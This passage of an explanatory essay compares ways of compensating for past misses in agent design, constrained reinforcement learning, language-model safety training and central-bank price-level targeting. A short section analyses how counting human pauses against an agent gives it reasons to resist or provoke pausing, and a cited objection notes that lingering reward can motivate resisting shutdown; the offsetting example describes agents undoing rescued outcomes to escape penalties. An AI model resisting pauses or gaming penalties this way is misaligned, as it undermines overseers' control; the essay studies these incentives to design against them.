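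Dima and colleagues' algorithm for several quantities likewise shifts the set of acceptable totals into the new range and shrinks it if necessary, without subtracting what the agent received. Neither version makes up for earlier bad luck. But Dima and colleagues also give a more general scheme, which requires only that the expected total be right. Aiming for 14 after a week of 6 and for 6 after a week of 14 would satisfy it, so a designer could add compensation without giving up the guarantee.

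Bad luck can even lower the agent's aim. Suppose a first week of 6 means a conveyor has broken, and the agent can deliver at most 10 in the second week. The formula then gives an aim of about 6.7 after the bad week and 13.3 after the good one. The expected total is still 20, but the actual total is now about 12.7 or 27.3.

In the post's main example, the people who give the instructions do the compensating. A household that eats 21 apples a week and wants 5 in reserve sends its AI butler to buy

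$$E=21+(5-x)$$

apples, where $x$ is the number it has left. If the butler brings back 4 too few, the household will have 4 fewer left the next week and will ask for 4 more. The household has a level target for its stock, and the butler starts each trip without a debt.

Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, use an aspiration in a different way. Their agent compares its average return over 100 episodes, $\bar G$, with its target return, $G^*$, and calculates the fraction of the target that it is missing:

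$$\beta=1-\frac{\bar G}{G^*}.$$

The rule combines a window with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 on $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ makes the agent explore more but leaves its overall target unchanged, so in the terms of section 1, the agent learns from its misses and does not repay them. In one test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart for an average of 195 steps. If it had been managing half of that, $\beta$ would be one half, and the agent would try more unfamiliar actions instead of aiming for 292 steps. The agent learned faster than the standard methods that Tsuboya and colleagues compared it with.

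### Misses that should not count

A designer can leave some misses out of the balance altogether:

$$D_t=D_{t-1}+c_t(x^*-x_t),$$

where $c_t$ is 1 for a miss that counts and 0 for one that doesn't. Svensson thinks an average inflation target may need an escape clause of this kind. In July 2000, Australia introduced a 10% tax on goods and services, which raised consumer prices by 3%. Everyone had seen the increase coming, and Australia's central bank did not try to reverse it. Under a strict five-year average, it would have had to push inflation about 0.75 percentage points below its target for the next four years.

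A rule can also count only what a limit prevented the agent from doing. Bernanke and colleagues tested a rule by Reifschneider and Williams under which the bank records the interest rate cuts it would have made if rates could go below zero. The bank later keeps rates lower than usual until it has made up for those missed cuts. The loss was 8.0, slightly less than under the best temporary target in the table. A delivery agent could similarly record the hours it lost to a broken conveyor, but not the units it lost through poor planning.

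People can also cause a miss by pausing or correcting the agent. Counting such a miss would give the agent a reason to avoid being paused. This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result. Suppose, as in section 4, that an agent earns $20x-x^2$ points for delivering $x$ units in a week. An engineer pauses it for two days, so it delivers 6 units instead of 10.

| Treatment of the pause | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total |
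|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Agent has to repay the 4 units | 84 | 84 | 168 |
| Agent owes nothing | 84 | 100 | 184 |
| Agent owes nothing and scores week 1 as if it had delivered 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

With the debt, the agent loses 32 points from the pause instead of 16. Cancelling the debt removes only half the agent's reason to resist, because it still loses 16 points in the week of the pause. To make the agent indifferent to the pause, a designer has to make up for those points as well.

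Too much credit could instead lead the agent to try to provoke a pause. If a jam had already limited it to 6 units that week, scoring the week as 10 would give it 16 points for being paused. The credit should match what the agent could have expected to earn without the pause, which the overseer would have to estimate.

Corrections are harder to classify. If the agent packs the wrong goods and a supervisor makes it repack them, the lost time is partly the agent's fault. The overseer could count the packing error against the agent, but not the time the supervisor spent checking. If checking time also counted against the agent, it would be better off when nobody checked.

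The customer may still need the 4 units. If the overseer always adds them to the next week's order, an agent that foresees this will expect to lose 32 points, just as it would if it owed the units. Spreading them over four weeks would reduce the repayment loss from 16 points to 4, and giving them to another agent would remove that loss.

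## Which past misses can be made good

An agent that delivers too few parts can often make up for it later, because late parts still complete the customer's machine. Other misses do harm that no later effort can reverse. Suppose a warehouse shelf can safely hold 20 crates, and the agent puts 23 on it one week and 17 the next. The average load is 20, but if the shelf bent in the first week, the lighter load won't straighten it.

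Call the amount by which an agent exceeds a limit its *violation*, and count it as negative when the agent stays below the limit. The violations here are +3 and −3. A designer can add them up in several ways:

| Measure | +3, then −3 | −3, then +3 | +1, +1, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Highest running total | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum of positive parts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of squared positive parts | 9 | 9 | 3 |

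The plain sum allows *error cancellation*, in which a surplus in one period offsets a violation in another. This sum suits a limit on a total, such as a yearly electricity allowance. The highest running total allows saving but not borrowing. For example, an advertising agent with a daily allowance can spend less today and more tomorrow, but it can't spend money it hasn't yet received.

The sum of positive parts leaves out surpluses, so every violation counts in full. It suits harm that is permanent and grows in proportion to the excess. Squaring suits harm that grows faster than the excess, but it gives small violations little weight. A hundred violations of 0.1 add up to 10, but their squares add up to 1.

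*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives two examples of harm that doesn't average out. In a power grid, repeated violations put mechanical or thermal stress on equipment. In automated anaesthesia, even a few severe violations may injure the patient irreversibly.

### From long-run totals to counting every violation

Much of the research on this choice concerns agents that learn while they work and so make mistakes at first. Researchers judge such an agent by its total violation of the limits and by its *regret*, which is how much worse it does than the best fixed choice or policy that stays within them. They want both to be *sublinear*, meaning that they grow more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero.

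Early methods limited only the plain sum of violations. Mahdavi and colleagues did this in 2012 to save computing time, because forcing every single choice to respect complicated limits can be slow. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, objected that choices well inside the limits could then cancel out violations. They wrote $[g_t]_+=\max(0,g_t)$ for the positive part of the violation in round $t$ and designed a method that guarantees

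$$\sum_{t=1}^T\left([g_t]_+\right)^2=O(\sqrt T),$$

which means that the sum grows no faster than a constant times $\sqrt T$. A standard inequality then limits the unsquared sum as well:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T[g_t]_+\le\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^T\left([g_t]_+\right)^2}=O(T^{3/4}).$$

Mahdavi and colleagues had achieved the same rate, but only for the plain sum. In a small simulation, the 2012 method swung back and forth across the limits, while the new one followed them closely. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, later reduced the rate for positive parts to $T^{1/4}$ without making regret grow faster.

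The same change came later to reinforcement learning. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, an agent maximises its reward while keeping some other quantity, such as a safety score, above a threshold $c$ on average. In each episode $k$ it follows a policy $\pi_k$, whose expected safety score is $V^{\pi_k}$. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, compare two measures of violation over $K$ episodes:

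$$\text{weak: }\sum_{k=1}^K\left(c-V^{\pi_k}\right),\qquad \text{strong: }\sum_{k=1}^K\left[c-V^{\pi_k}\right]_+.$$

An agent that is unsafe in every second episode and overly careful in between can have a weak violation of zero, because the careful episodes cancel out the unsafe ones. Müller and colleagues object that if a vehicle crashes into a wall, driving it too cautiously in the next episode doesn't help. The strong violation doesn't allow this cancelling, so a limit on it also limits the weak violation, but not the other way round. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) cites a result that the strong violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when the weak violation is zero.

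Efroni and colleagues had already found a method with sublinear strong violation in 2020, but it is slow because it has to solve large linear programs. Practitioners prefer *primal-dual* methods, which alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the penalty for violations. All the efficient methods of this kind had guarantees only for the weak measure until Müller and colleagues proved that one can achieve sublinear strong regret and violation in an unknown environment, if some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare.

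Their guarantee limited total violation over $T$ episodes to $T^{0.93}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A few months later, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced that limit to $\sqrt T$. If we also ignore constants, the older limit allows an average violation of 0.38 per episode over a million episodes, and the newer one allows 0.001.

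### The multiplier as the trainer's memory

In a primal-dual method, the penalty for violations has a weight $\lambda$, called a *multiplier*. If $v_k$ is the violation in episode $k$, the usual update is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\min\bigl(\lambda_{\max},\ \max(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta v_k)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. This is the balance with a ceiling and a floor from section 5, with violations in place of missed deliveries. It belongs to the trainer's memory, though, which section 1 distinguished from the agent's, because the policy doesn't observe the multiplier when it chooses an action.

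The usual update can also cause the alternating violations and surpluses that cancel out in the weak measure. After a violation, the multiplier rises until the agent becomes overly safe. The surplus then lowers the multiplier until the agent violates the limit again. The average of all the policies approaches the best one, but the latest policy may keep swinging around it. In simple simulated environments, Müller and colleagues found that standard methods failed to achieve sublinear strong regret, so the problem is more than a gap in the proofs.

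Researchers have removed cancellation with very different kinds of memory. Suppose the violations are +3, −1, −1 and −1, with $\eta=1$ and a high ceiling. The multiplier then takes these values:

| Update rule | After +3 | After −1 | After −1 | After −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Half fades each time | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds only positive violations | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses only the latest violation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
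| Switches between zero and a maximum | maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Müller and colleagues damp the swings by combining fading, at a much slower rate than in the table, with a term that keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. Yi and colleagues add only positive violations, so their multiplier never falls. Yuan and Lamperski use only the latest violation, and Stradi and colleagues use the switch.

A training method can therefore keep a long record of violations without letting later surpluses offset them. Each violation raises Yi and colleagues' multiplier, which makes the trainer stricter, and no amount of good behaviour lowers it.

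### Methods from 2026

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) starts with a method that lets slack in some episodes cancel constraint violations in others, and changes it to accumulate only positive estimated violations. The new version limits strong violation, which is the total without cancellation, to about the square root of the number of episodes.

In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) consider a supervisor that chooses one of several ready-made controllers for each run of a machine. The supervisor estimates the cost of each choice. If its preferred mix of choices fits the budget, it sets the penalty weight to zero. Otherwise it uses the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost down to the budget, up to a maximum. It doesn't use a record of past violations to set the weight. Past runs affect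 the weight only by improving the cost estimates, so in the terms of section 1 the supervisor learns from its misses but doesn't repay them.

In simulations of a quadrotor drone and a building, the method's total violation was 6 to 9 times lower than that of methods whose penalty depends on accumulated violations, and its regret was lower or comparable. Pandit and colleagues also don't let good rounds cancel bad ones when they measure regret. An agent can earn more than the best safe policy by breaking the limit, and in a plain sum those gains would offset rounds in which it performed badly.

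Zuo and colleagues reduce violations by requiring the agent to keep a margin inside the limit. The margin is large early on, when the agent's estimates are poor, and shrinks as it learns. Earlier researchers had used margins too, but their proofs let the total margin offset the total violation, so caution in later episodes could make up for violations in earlier ones. Under the strong measure, the margin has to be at least as large as the likely error in each episode. The total violation then stays nearly constant however long the agent runs.

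This safety comes with a weaker guarantee for strong regret, because their bound grows as $T^{5/6}$ rather than $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for the $\sqrt T$ methods. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) goes further and presents a method that keeps every episode within the limits while the agent learns. To guarantee no violations from the start, an agent generally needs some prior knowledge of what is safe. Pandit and colleagues note that methods with this guarantee in their setting rely on a known safe action.

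Cancellation is still in use where the limit applies to a long-run average. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add the running sum of violations, $z_t$, to what the agent observes. They also change its reward to

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1}),$$

where $\Phi$ is zero when $z$ is zero or negative and rises with $z$ when it is positive. As with the similar reward in section 3, the total penalty depends only on the final sum. An agent that exceeds the limit by 3 pays a penalty and gets all of it back when it later stays 3 below. If it stays below the limit first, it never pays anything.

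This is a level target with an augmented state. It is a reasonable design for one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a wireless transmitter that has to keep its average delay within a limit. But if individual users suffer from long delays, short delays for other users don't help them.

Yu and colleagues contrast their method with one by Sootla and colleagues, which tracks the remaining safety budget and imposes an infinite penalty as soon as the agent exceeds it. The agent can save part of its budget for later but can never make up for an overrun. The same is true under the highest running total in the first table.

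### Cancellation inside an average

Even a strong measure can miss some violations because it uses a policy's *expected* cost. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 1 per episode. A policy with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 2 in the other half has no violation under this measure, although it exceeds 1 half the time. Measuring the excess in each episode before averaging would give a violation of 0.5. The designer has to choose whether to measure harm in each episode or on average across episodes before deciding whether surpluses can offset violations.

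Pandit and colleagues' main guarantee holds on average across the conditions in which a controller runs, so a safe choice on a mild day can offset an unsafe one on a cold day. They also give a version that applies the budget to each set of conditions separately.

Language models have a similar problem. Developers may train a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of its answers below a threshold. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that very safe answers can then make up for unsafe ones, and calls this "safety compensation". For example, if any answer with a harmfulness score above zero is unsafe, a model whose answers to two prompts score −10 and +5 averages −2.5 and meets a threshold of zero, although the second answer is unsafe.

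In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already acceptable but whose answers were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training under the limit on average cost didn't make it safer. When they penalised the positive part of each answer's cost instead, the number of unsafe answers fell. The person who receives a harmful answer gains nothing from a harmless answer to someone else, so the designer should count negative costs as zero before averaging.

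### Toxic exposure over a day, a month and longer

The right period can be as hard to choose as the right unit. As section 3 mentioned, exposure to toxic substances can do harm both immediately and over months. Mertens and colleagues tested this with a simulated workplace in which three workers share three tasks every day for 30 days. A worker's dose is

$$(1-\text{skill})\times\text{toxicity of the task},$$

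plus random variation, and never less than zero. Without the variation, the daily doses are:

| Worker | Skill | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Mertens and colleagues trained agents to consider workers' daily doses, monthly totals, long-run averages, or all three. The dose limits are 25 a day and 400 a month. Each worker contributes a score that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the dose passes the limit, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of these scores.

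| What the agent considered | Schedule it learned |
|---|---|
| Daily doses | Workers mostly keep the tasks that match their skill |
| Monthly totals | Workers rotate, and all three end the month near 400, with some days over the daily limit |
| Long-run averages | Workers 1 and 2 rotate and stay under 400, while worker 3 exceeds it |
| All three | Worker 3 does the most toxic task even more often than under long-run averages |

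The daily and monthly limits conflict. If worker 1 always does task 1, nobody exceeds 25 on an average day, but worker 1 receives $30\times17.5=525$ in a month. If someone else does the task for a day, they receive a dose of 28 or 56. Days on an easier task bring worker 1's monthly total back down, but they can't reverse the harm from a single large dose to worker 2 or 3.

In fact, no schedule can keep all three workers within the monthly limit on average. Dividing each worker's dose by $1-\text{skill}$ gives the toxicity of that day's task. The workers cover all three tasks every day, so these figures always add up to 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. If each worker received exactly 400, they would add up to only

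$$\frac{400}{0.25}+\frac{400}{0.4}+\frac{400}{0.8}=3{,}100.$$

Somebody therefore has to exceed 400. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more workers or better protection. No rule for making up past exposure would solve the problem.

The difference between the monthly and long-run schedules is weaker evidence about timescales. If the three workers shared the exposure equally, each would receive about 406 and score 0.47, for a total of 1.4. If worker 3 did task 1 every day and received 1,680, the other two would score almost 1 each, for a total of nearly 2. The monthly score is therefore also higher when worker 3 always does task 1, so the balanced schedule probably didn't maximise it. Mertens and colleagues used a different training method for each objective, which may explain the difference between the schedules. They present the experiment only as an illustration.

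The sacrifice comes from adding up the workers' scores, so that safety for two of them makes up for harm to the third. Because a worker's score can't fall below zero, extra exposure for someone already far over the limit barely lowers the total. A designer could avoid this by scoring each schedule by its worst-off worker, which would favour equal exposure.

### When an agent should undo its own effects

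An agent can also reverse what it has done to its surroundings. *Offsetting* means undoing the effects of its own earlier actions in order to return to a baseline. It can arise when designers try to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a common approach, which gives the agent the reward

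$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent acts, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the difference between the two states, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

The starting state is an obvious baseline, but it penalises changes the agent didn't cause. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and agents with this baseline often took the dish off the belt to stop the person eating it. The usual alternative is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted.

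That baseline has a different fault, which is that it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase now counts as a difference from the baseline. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 15 points by leaving the vase safe. It loses far fewer if it immediately puts the vase back on the belt to break, and it still keeps the 50 points.

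A *stepwise* baseline compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in the last step only. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase. From then on, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back on the belt would bring a new penalty. The comparison has to include several future steps, because the vase breaks only when it reaches the end of the belt.

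The baseline of never having acted resembles a level target, since the agent keeps incurring a penalty for its accumulated effect until it has reversed it. Under the stepwise baseline, each step's effect counts only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later, much like under a rate target.

Krakovna and colleagues tested both baselines with several ways of measuring differences. With the baseline of never having acted, agents put the vase back on the belt under most of the measures that penalised its removal, but with the stepwise baseline they left it safe under every measure. Agents penalised only for irreversible changes behaved well with either baseline, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so they had no penalty to escape.

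*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent should undo an effect of its own action. The agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The open door and the coming damage then become part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. If the baseline is instead the world in which the agent never acted, the vase is still standing there, and the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

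Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the difference between the two vases. The agent should undo opening the door, which was only a means of getting to the shop, but it should not undo saving the vase on the belt, which was the purpose of the task. Neither baseline makes this distinction, since one encourages both kinds of undoing and the other encourages neither.

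The agent can make good an open door by closing it, but only while the vase inside is still standing. Once the vase has broken beyond repair, the penalty for it continues whatever the agent does, so the penalty no longer affects the agent's choices.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a baseline in which the agent never acted and relying on the task reward to protect the result. The agent would earn points at every step while the rescued vase is intact, instead of 50 points once. If it earned more than 1 point per step, it would lose more points than it saved by putting the vase back.

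Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. A reward large enough to make the agent protect a result may also lead it to ignore the harmful side effects of preserving that result. Many tasks have no clear end and give rewards throughout. And an agent that continues to earn reward after finishing its work has a reason to resist being switched off.

They also warned that doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. If an agent driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that such an agent wouldn't be penalised for damage that a crash would have caused anyway, such as spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still unsolved, and that designers needed a new baseline that would lead an agent to close the door but not to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

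## Whether a promise to compensate is believed and kept

The customer whose machine needs 40 units benefits from a late delivery even if no one expected it, but the central bank in section 2 gains from its later deflation only if firms believe beforehand that it will happen. Firms have good reason to doubt the bank's promise.

### Why the bank would rather not keep its promise

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. A government can try to discourage building by announcing that it won't pay for flood defences there. But if people build anyway, the government will want to protect them. Builders who foresee this ignore the announcement. The government's plan is *time inconsistent* because it is the best plan at the start, but the government would prefer to drop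 it when it has to be carried out.

The example from section 2 has the same structure. A cost-push shock of 1 hits in period 0, and the bank promises that prices will fall by 0.2 in period 1. If firms believe the promise, it has the same effect as reducing the shock to 0.8. By period 1 the shock is gone, and the bank can no longer change the loss in period 0.

| Case | Loss in period 0 | Loss in period 1 | Total |
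|---|---|---|---|
| The bank promises nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Firms believe the promise and the bank keeps it | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Firms believe the promise and the bank breaks it | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Firms ignore the promise and the bank keeps it | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

The bank could have good motives and still break its word. The loss approximates household welfare, so in period 1 households would also be better off without the deflation. Firms can work this out in period 0. According to *Limited Commitment, Endogenous Credibility and the Challenges of Price-level Targeting* (Cateau and Shukayev, 2018), people may not believe such a promise unless an institution holds the policymaker to account or the policymaker has a reputation to protect.

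The table shows that breaking the promise reduces the bank's loss by 0.08 once, so its reputation would have to be worth more than that for the bank to keep its promise. If firms never believe the bank again after it breaks a promise, each later shock of the same size produces a loss of 0.50 instead of 0.40. A bank that expects even one more such shock, and doesn't discount it heavily, should therefore keep its word. The argument is weaker if shocks are rare, if firms soon forget, or if the bank's leaders expect to leave before the next shock.

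### What disbelief costs

Suppose firms expect no reversal at all. The price-setting equation is then

$$\pi = 0.5x + u,$$

with $u=1$ in period 0 and $u=0$ afterwards, and the loss in each period is $\pi^2+0.25x^2$. A bank that forgets the shock once it has passed acts as it does under discretion in section 2, with inflation of 0.5 in period 0 and a total loss of 0.5.

If the bank instead reverses the whole price rise in period 1, it needs inflation of −0.5. With no shock, this requires an output gap of −1 and adds another 0.5 to the loss. The total loss is 1.0, twice the loss from forgetting.

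If a bank knew in advance that it would have to reverse the rise, and that nobody would believe it would do so, it could reduce its loss by responding more strongly to the shock. It would do best to hold inflation to 0.25 in period 0, with an output gap of −1.5, so that it had less to reverse. Its total loss would be 0.75, which is still 50% more than the loss from forgetting.

Firms may also believe the bank in part. Let $q$ be the share of the promised fall in prices that they expect. If the bank promises a fall of $\varepsilon$ and keeps its word, its total loss is

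$$\tfrac12(1-q\varepsilon)^2+2\varepsilon^2.$$

The best promise is $\varepsilon=q/(4+q^2)$, which gives a loss of $2/(4+q^2)$.

| Share of the promise that firms expect | Loss from promising 0.2 | Best promise | Loss from the best promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.580 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.531 | 0.062 | 0.492 |
| 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.118 | 0.471 |
| 0.75 | 0.441 | 0.164 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

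If firms only half believe the bank's promise, the bank gets less than a third of the gain it would get from full belief, even if it adjusts the promise to suit. A bank that promises 0.2 however much firms believe it does worse than one that promises nothing when firms expect less than about 42% of the fall. Compensating does less good when firms doubt the promise, but just as much harm. A bank that firms only half believe should therefore promise less, which is another reason for the partial rules in section 5.

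### Models in which belief can fail

In 2005, James Yetman made a similar point about Svensson's free lunch. He showed that an inflation target may be better than a price-level target if even a small share of people form their expectations by a rule of thumb or don't fully understand the policy.

In Cateau and Shukayev's model, the bank follows the best price-level path from section 2, but it may start a new path whenever returning to the old one would harm society by more than a fixed threshold. People know this and form their expectations accordingly, so their belief in the bank's promise depends on whether the bank will have reason to keep it. Earlier researchers had assumed that a bank abandons its plans with a fixed probability, however much harm keeping them would do.

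In the simulations, the bank never reset its path when the threshold was above 1.6% of a year's output, and it reset almost every period as the threshold approached zero. Between about 0.4% and 1.6%, the same threshold could produce at least two stable outcomes, one with few resets and one with more resets and more volatile inflation and output. A likely reason is that expectations of a reset are partly self-fulfilling. If people doubt that the bank will reverse a price rise, they raise prices further, which makes the reversal more damaging and a reset more likely.

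In the main version of the model, the bank has to keep its path unchanged for at least five years to achieve 75% of the gain from full commitment. A right to abandon compensation when it becomes too burdensome therefore reduces the gain from commitment even in periods when the bank doesn't use that right.

Bodenstein, Hebden and Winkler (2019), in *Learning and Misperception*, modelled a central bank that always keeps its word. People in the model understand the economy but have to estimate the bank's policy rule from the interest rates it sets. When the bank switches from an inflation target to a price-level target, rates begin to differ from what people expected, and at first they attribute much of the difference to one-off decisions. In the main version of the model, beliefs move about halfway to the new rule in five years and almost all the way in fifteen.

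Learning nearly stops when interest rates reach zero, because the bank then sets the same rate under either rule. In the researchers' simulation of a deep recession, people's beliefs hardly moved for the first 14 quarters. The researchers measured losses from five years before the recession to five years after it began, and also over the long run. The table sets the loss under a permanent inflation target at 1.

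| When the bank adopts a price-level target | Loss around the recession | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| As the recession begins | 1.013 | 0.449 |
| Four years earlier | 0.440 | 0.236 |
| Early enough for everyone to understand it fully | 0.169 | 0.151 |

A bank that switches as the recession begins gets no help from expectations, so prices fall as far as they would have under the inflation target. It then has to make up a larger shortfall by letting inflation run higher afterward.

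These results also cast doubt on the temporary price-level targets in section 5, which did well in simulations where everyone understood them. In Bodenstein and colleagues' model, a central bank uses such a target only when people can learn least about it from interest rates, and people unlearn what they have learned once the bank returns to its inflation target. This result depends partly on the assumption that people never consider that the bank might alternate between two rules. But the researchers expect that even people who did consider this might need several recessions to learn the policy.

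When people in the model could see the *notional rate*, which is the interest rate the rule would set if rates could go below zero, they learned the rule sooner and inflation was noticeably steadier. Whether people believe the bank will compensate can therefore depend on whether they can see what it would do if it could cut rates further.

In *Price level targeting with evolving credibility* (2020), Seppo Honkapohja and Kaushik Mitra model how people's belief in the bank's announced price path changes with experience. People can forecast prices from that path or from past data, and they rely more on whichever method has been more accurate. The outcome depends heavily on how much people trust the path at the start and on how far the path begins from current prices. Honkapohja and Mitra report that their results fit Sweden's experience in the 1930s.

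### Sweden in the 1930s

Sweden left the gold standard in September 1931, and its government announced that monetary policy would preserve the krona's purchasing power at home. The target was a constant price level. Consumer prices stayed fairly steady over the next few years.

The episode is weak evidence that people will believe a promise to compensate. In 1933 the central bank also fixed the krona's exchange rate against the British pound, so the price target alone did not keep prices steady. Consumer prices also never moved far from their starting level, so the bank never had to show that it would carry out a large and painful reversal.

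### The Federal Reserve from 2020 to 2025

The Federal Reserve announced its makeup strategy in August 2020, after a decade in which inflation had mostly stayed below 2%. The wording was ambiguous. Clarida, then the Fed's vice chair, described the strategy as a temporary price-level target that gives way to an ordinary inflation target once the conditions for raising rates have been met (quoted in Romer and Romer, 2024, *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*). On that reading, the Fed promised to make up for low inflation but not high inflation.

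Coulter, Duncan and Martínez-García (2022), in *Flexible Average Inflation Targeting*, read the same statement as symmetric. They argue that the Fed mentioned shortfalls because shortfalls were its recent problem, and that it didn't mean to rule out compensating for overshoots. If specialists disagreed about what the Fed had promised, households and firms can hardly have known exactly what to expect.

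In September 2020 the Fed said it expected to keep interest rates near zero until the labour market had reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed 2% moderately for some time.

Inflation over the previous twelve months passed 2% in March 2021, reached 5% by October and peaked at 6.8% in June 2022. The Fed began raising rates in March 2022 and raised them by 5.25 percentage points over 16 months.

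The Fed had promised a moderate overshoot after a period of low inflation, but a much larger one came within months, so the strategy's main promise was never tested. When Powell, then the Fed's chair, announced the end of the strategy in August 2025, he said the idea of an intentional, moderate overshoot "had proved irrelevant".

He gave other reasons too. Interest rates were well above their 2010s level, so the zero limit was no longer the Fed's main concern. The Fed had also concluded that a statement written for one set of conditions had caused some confusion about how it would respond to high inflation.

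Powell also said the public's expectations helped bring inflation down without a sharp rise in unemployment. Through several years of high inflation, people kept expecting about 2% in the long run, rather than the period below 2% that would follow under a full price-level target. The Fed's experience shows that belief in a rate target can survive a large miss, but it provides no comparable evidence about a level target.

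### Did averaging make inflation worse?

Critics have asked whether the makeup strategy delayed the Fed's response in 2021. Researchers have reached conflicting answers, partly because they measured different things.

Romer and Romer read the Fed's statements, minutes and speeches, and concluded that averaging had little effect. By May 2021, inflation since the previous August had averaged 3.8% at an annual rate. Policymakers also expected it to stay above 2%, so the averaging strategy did not require them to wait longer before raising rates. They waited because their guidance also required maximum employment, which they interpreted ambitiously, and because they had moved away from raising rates in anticipation of inflation.

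Eggertsson and Kohn (2023), in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, give averaging a larger role. They argue that the strategy was biased towards inflation because it made up only for low inflation and responded only to employment that was too low. The guidance of September 2020 then strengthened the bias. They don't estimate how much inflation this caused, though they think an earlier response would probably have reduced inflation somewhat.

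Coulter and colleagues compared US inflation with a *synthetic control*, an estimate of what would have happened without the policy change, based on a weighted mix of comparison cases that had behaved similarly before it. From August 2020 to February 2022, US inflation was on average 1.18 percentage points higher than this estimate. The difference can include the effects of anything else that set the United States apart in those months, such as the $1.9 trillion spending package of 2021, so it isn't a clean measure of the effect of averaging.

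Coulter and colleagues used an economic model to isolate the effect of averaging, comparing several ways of calculating the average. In the model, averaging explained about 0.5 percentage points of inflation per quarter between late 2020 and late 2021. They think the Fed's guidance about interest rates did more to keep rates low for too long. In the same model, averaging would have made little difference over the period from 1984 to 2019, because its effects in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

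Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025), in *Did the Fed Do What It Said?*, estimated how the Fed's interest rate responded to inflation and unemployment. Before 2020 the interest rate responded to current inflation and not to average inflation. From August 2020 to May 2025 it responded strongly to average inflation over the previous 18 months and hardly at all to current inflation. They calculate that under its old rule the Fed would have started raising rates sooner and would not have had to raise them as far.

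| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Romer and Romer | Reading of the Fed's documents | Averaging had little effect; the employment goal mattered more |
| Eggertsson and Kohn | Reading of the framework and a simple model | Averaging and the employment goal both created a bias towards inflation, of unknown size |
| Coulter and colleagues | Synthetic control | Inflation was 1.18 points higher after the change of strategy |
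| Coulter and colleagues | Economic model | Averaging alone explains about 0.5 points |
| Cardamone and colleagues | Estimated interest-rate rule | The Fed responded to average inflation, which may have added to inflation |

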